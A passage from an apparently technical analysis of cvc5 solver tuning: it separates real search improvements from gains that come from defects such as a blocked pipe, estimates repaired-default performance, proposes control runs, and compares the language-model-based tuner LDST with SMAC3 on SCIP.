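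Some changes alter cvc5's search itself. On nonlinear integer problems, making cvc5 consider first whether a variable is zero let it solve 384 more problems in the round that introduced the change. Changing how it selects the facts relevant to its nonlinear reasoning added 520. On problems that combine arrays with bit-vectors, delaying a way of splitting cases on array positions added 234, and changing how cvc5 uses one of its decision rules added 134. These figures can't be added together, because each compares a new configuration with the one just before it.

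Extra time alone would not have let the default solve every problem that the tuned configuration solved in this last division. SMT-COMP's *QF_ABV (Model Validation Track)* (2025) reports that the official entry solved 4,749 of 5,214 problems with 1,200 seconds per problem. The division has only 35 other problems, so the official entry could have solved at most 4,784, while the tuned configuration solved 4,874 with 24 seconds per problem. Better search choices would explain this, but so would a blocked pipe, because more time doesn't help a stuck process finish.

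### What a repaired version would absorb

If cvc5's developers fixed the first three problems, the default configuration would close part of its gap with the tuned one. The experiments give a rough estimate of how much.

| Repair | Problems used for the prediction | Lead now | Predicted lead |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Schedule that fits the time limit | 20 selected nonlinear integer problems | 19 | 12 |
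| No option conflict | 20 selected linear integer problems | 7 | 3 |
| No blocked pipe | Unseen 2026 problems, equality with bit-vectors | 93 | 14 |
| No blocked pipe | Unseen 2026 problems, linear real arithmetic | 21 | 7 |

The last two rows assume that the repaired default would solve, within 24 seconds, every problem that has a long output, so they give the largest effect the repair is likely to have. Repairing the pipe alone would then cut the average gain for 2026 from 7.8% to 3.7%. On a log scale, the tuned configurations would keep 0.48 of their gain. The first two rows can't be scaled up to whole divisions because the researchers chose the problems in them from the tuned configuration's successes.

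By the earlier decision table, the gains from the pipe and the option conflict are specialised to defects. The shorter schedule is a legitimate specialisation to a 24-second limit, and the five parallel strategies are a legitimate specialisation to a machine with spare processors. Only the search choices are good candidates for general improvements.

There is little evidence that later releases improved the default. The release notes for versions 1.3.1 and 1.3.2, as reproduced by Debian, mention no repair to the schedule, the option conflict or the pipe. The notes list only important changes, so the developers may have made a repair without mentioning it. They have fixed such a defect before, when version 1.1.1 corrected a slowdown in reading piped input.

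Version 1.3.2 changes the search by adding a new way to derive facts about multiplication and making small improvements to the method for finding whole-number solutions to equations. Results for nonlinear and linear integer arithmetic could therefore change even if the three obstacles remain. Fedora (2026) has since packaged version 1.3.4, which is also available for testing.

### The missing runs

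Four sets of runs would show how much of the gain depends on the tuned build:

1. **The default and tuned configurations on one machine, with the original build.** Five new seeds on the 12,498 unseen problems from 2026 would take 124,980 runs. At 24 seconds each, this is at most 833 hours on the four-processor slots used for tuning, or about 3% of the roughly 24,220 slot-hours that the campaign consumed.
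2. **The default with a 24-second schedule, and the default with five parallel strategies, on the same problems.** These controls would show how much of the gain remains once the default can use its own strategies in time.
3. **Version 1.3.4 with its own default, the old default values and the tuned values.** If the default now solves about 212 of the 251 problems in equality with bit-vectors instead of 133, the developers have probably repaired the pipe.
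4. **Another solver with one of the search rules added.** The rule that considers zero first is simple enough to add to a solver such as Yices2, which solved 6,673 of the nonlinear integer problems from 2025. The comparison should use the modified Yices2 with the rule on and off, and count search steps as well as solved problems.

A second solver can't test every tuned change. In the SMT-COMP (2025) results for linear integer arithmetic, OpenSMT solved 4,583 of 4,895 problems and Yices2 solved 4,534, so both would be strong held-out solvers. But the largest reported gain on those problems, 327 in one round, came from switching off cvc5's sequence of strategies, and that change can't be tested on a solver that has no such sequence.

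The same gap exists in integer programming. *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents LDST, which gives a language model a summary of SCIP's log and lets it change some of 45 options at a time. After 50 proposals on a single easy instance, the best configuration took an average of 24% of the default's time on that instance and 50% on others from the same family, a retained gain of 0.48 across instances. For SMAC3, a newer version of SMAC, the figures were 43% and 80%, a retained gain of 0.27. This is good evidence that LDST finds better settings than SMAC3 with the same number of runs. But every run used SCIP 9.2.4 and the same random seed. On vehicle-routing problems, LDST's transferred configurations were also 19% slower than the default. LDST did much worse when the names and default values of the options were hidden, so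 it seems to rely on knowing what the options do. Settings chosen for their meaning may carry over to another solver better than settings found by trial and error, but testing this would require translating both LDST's and SMAC3's choices into the options of the same second solver.
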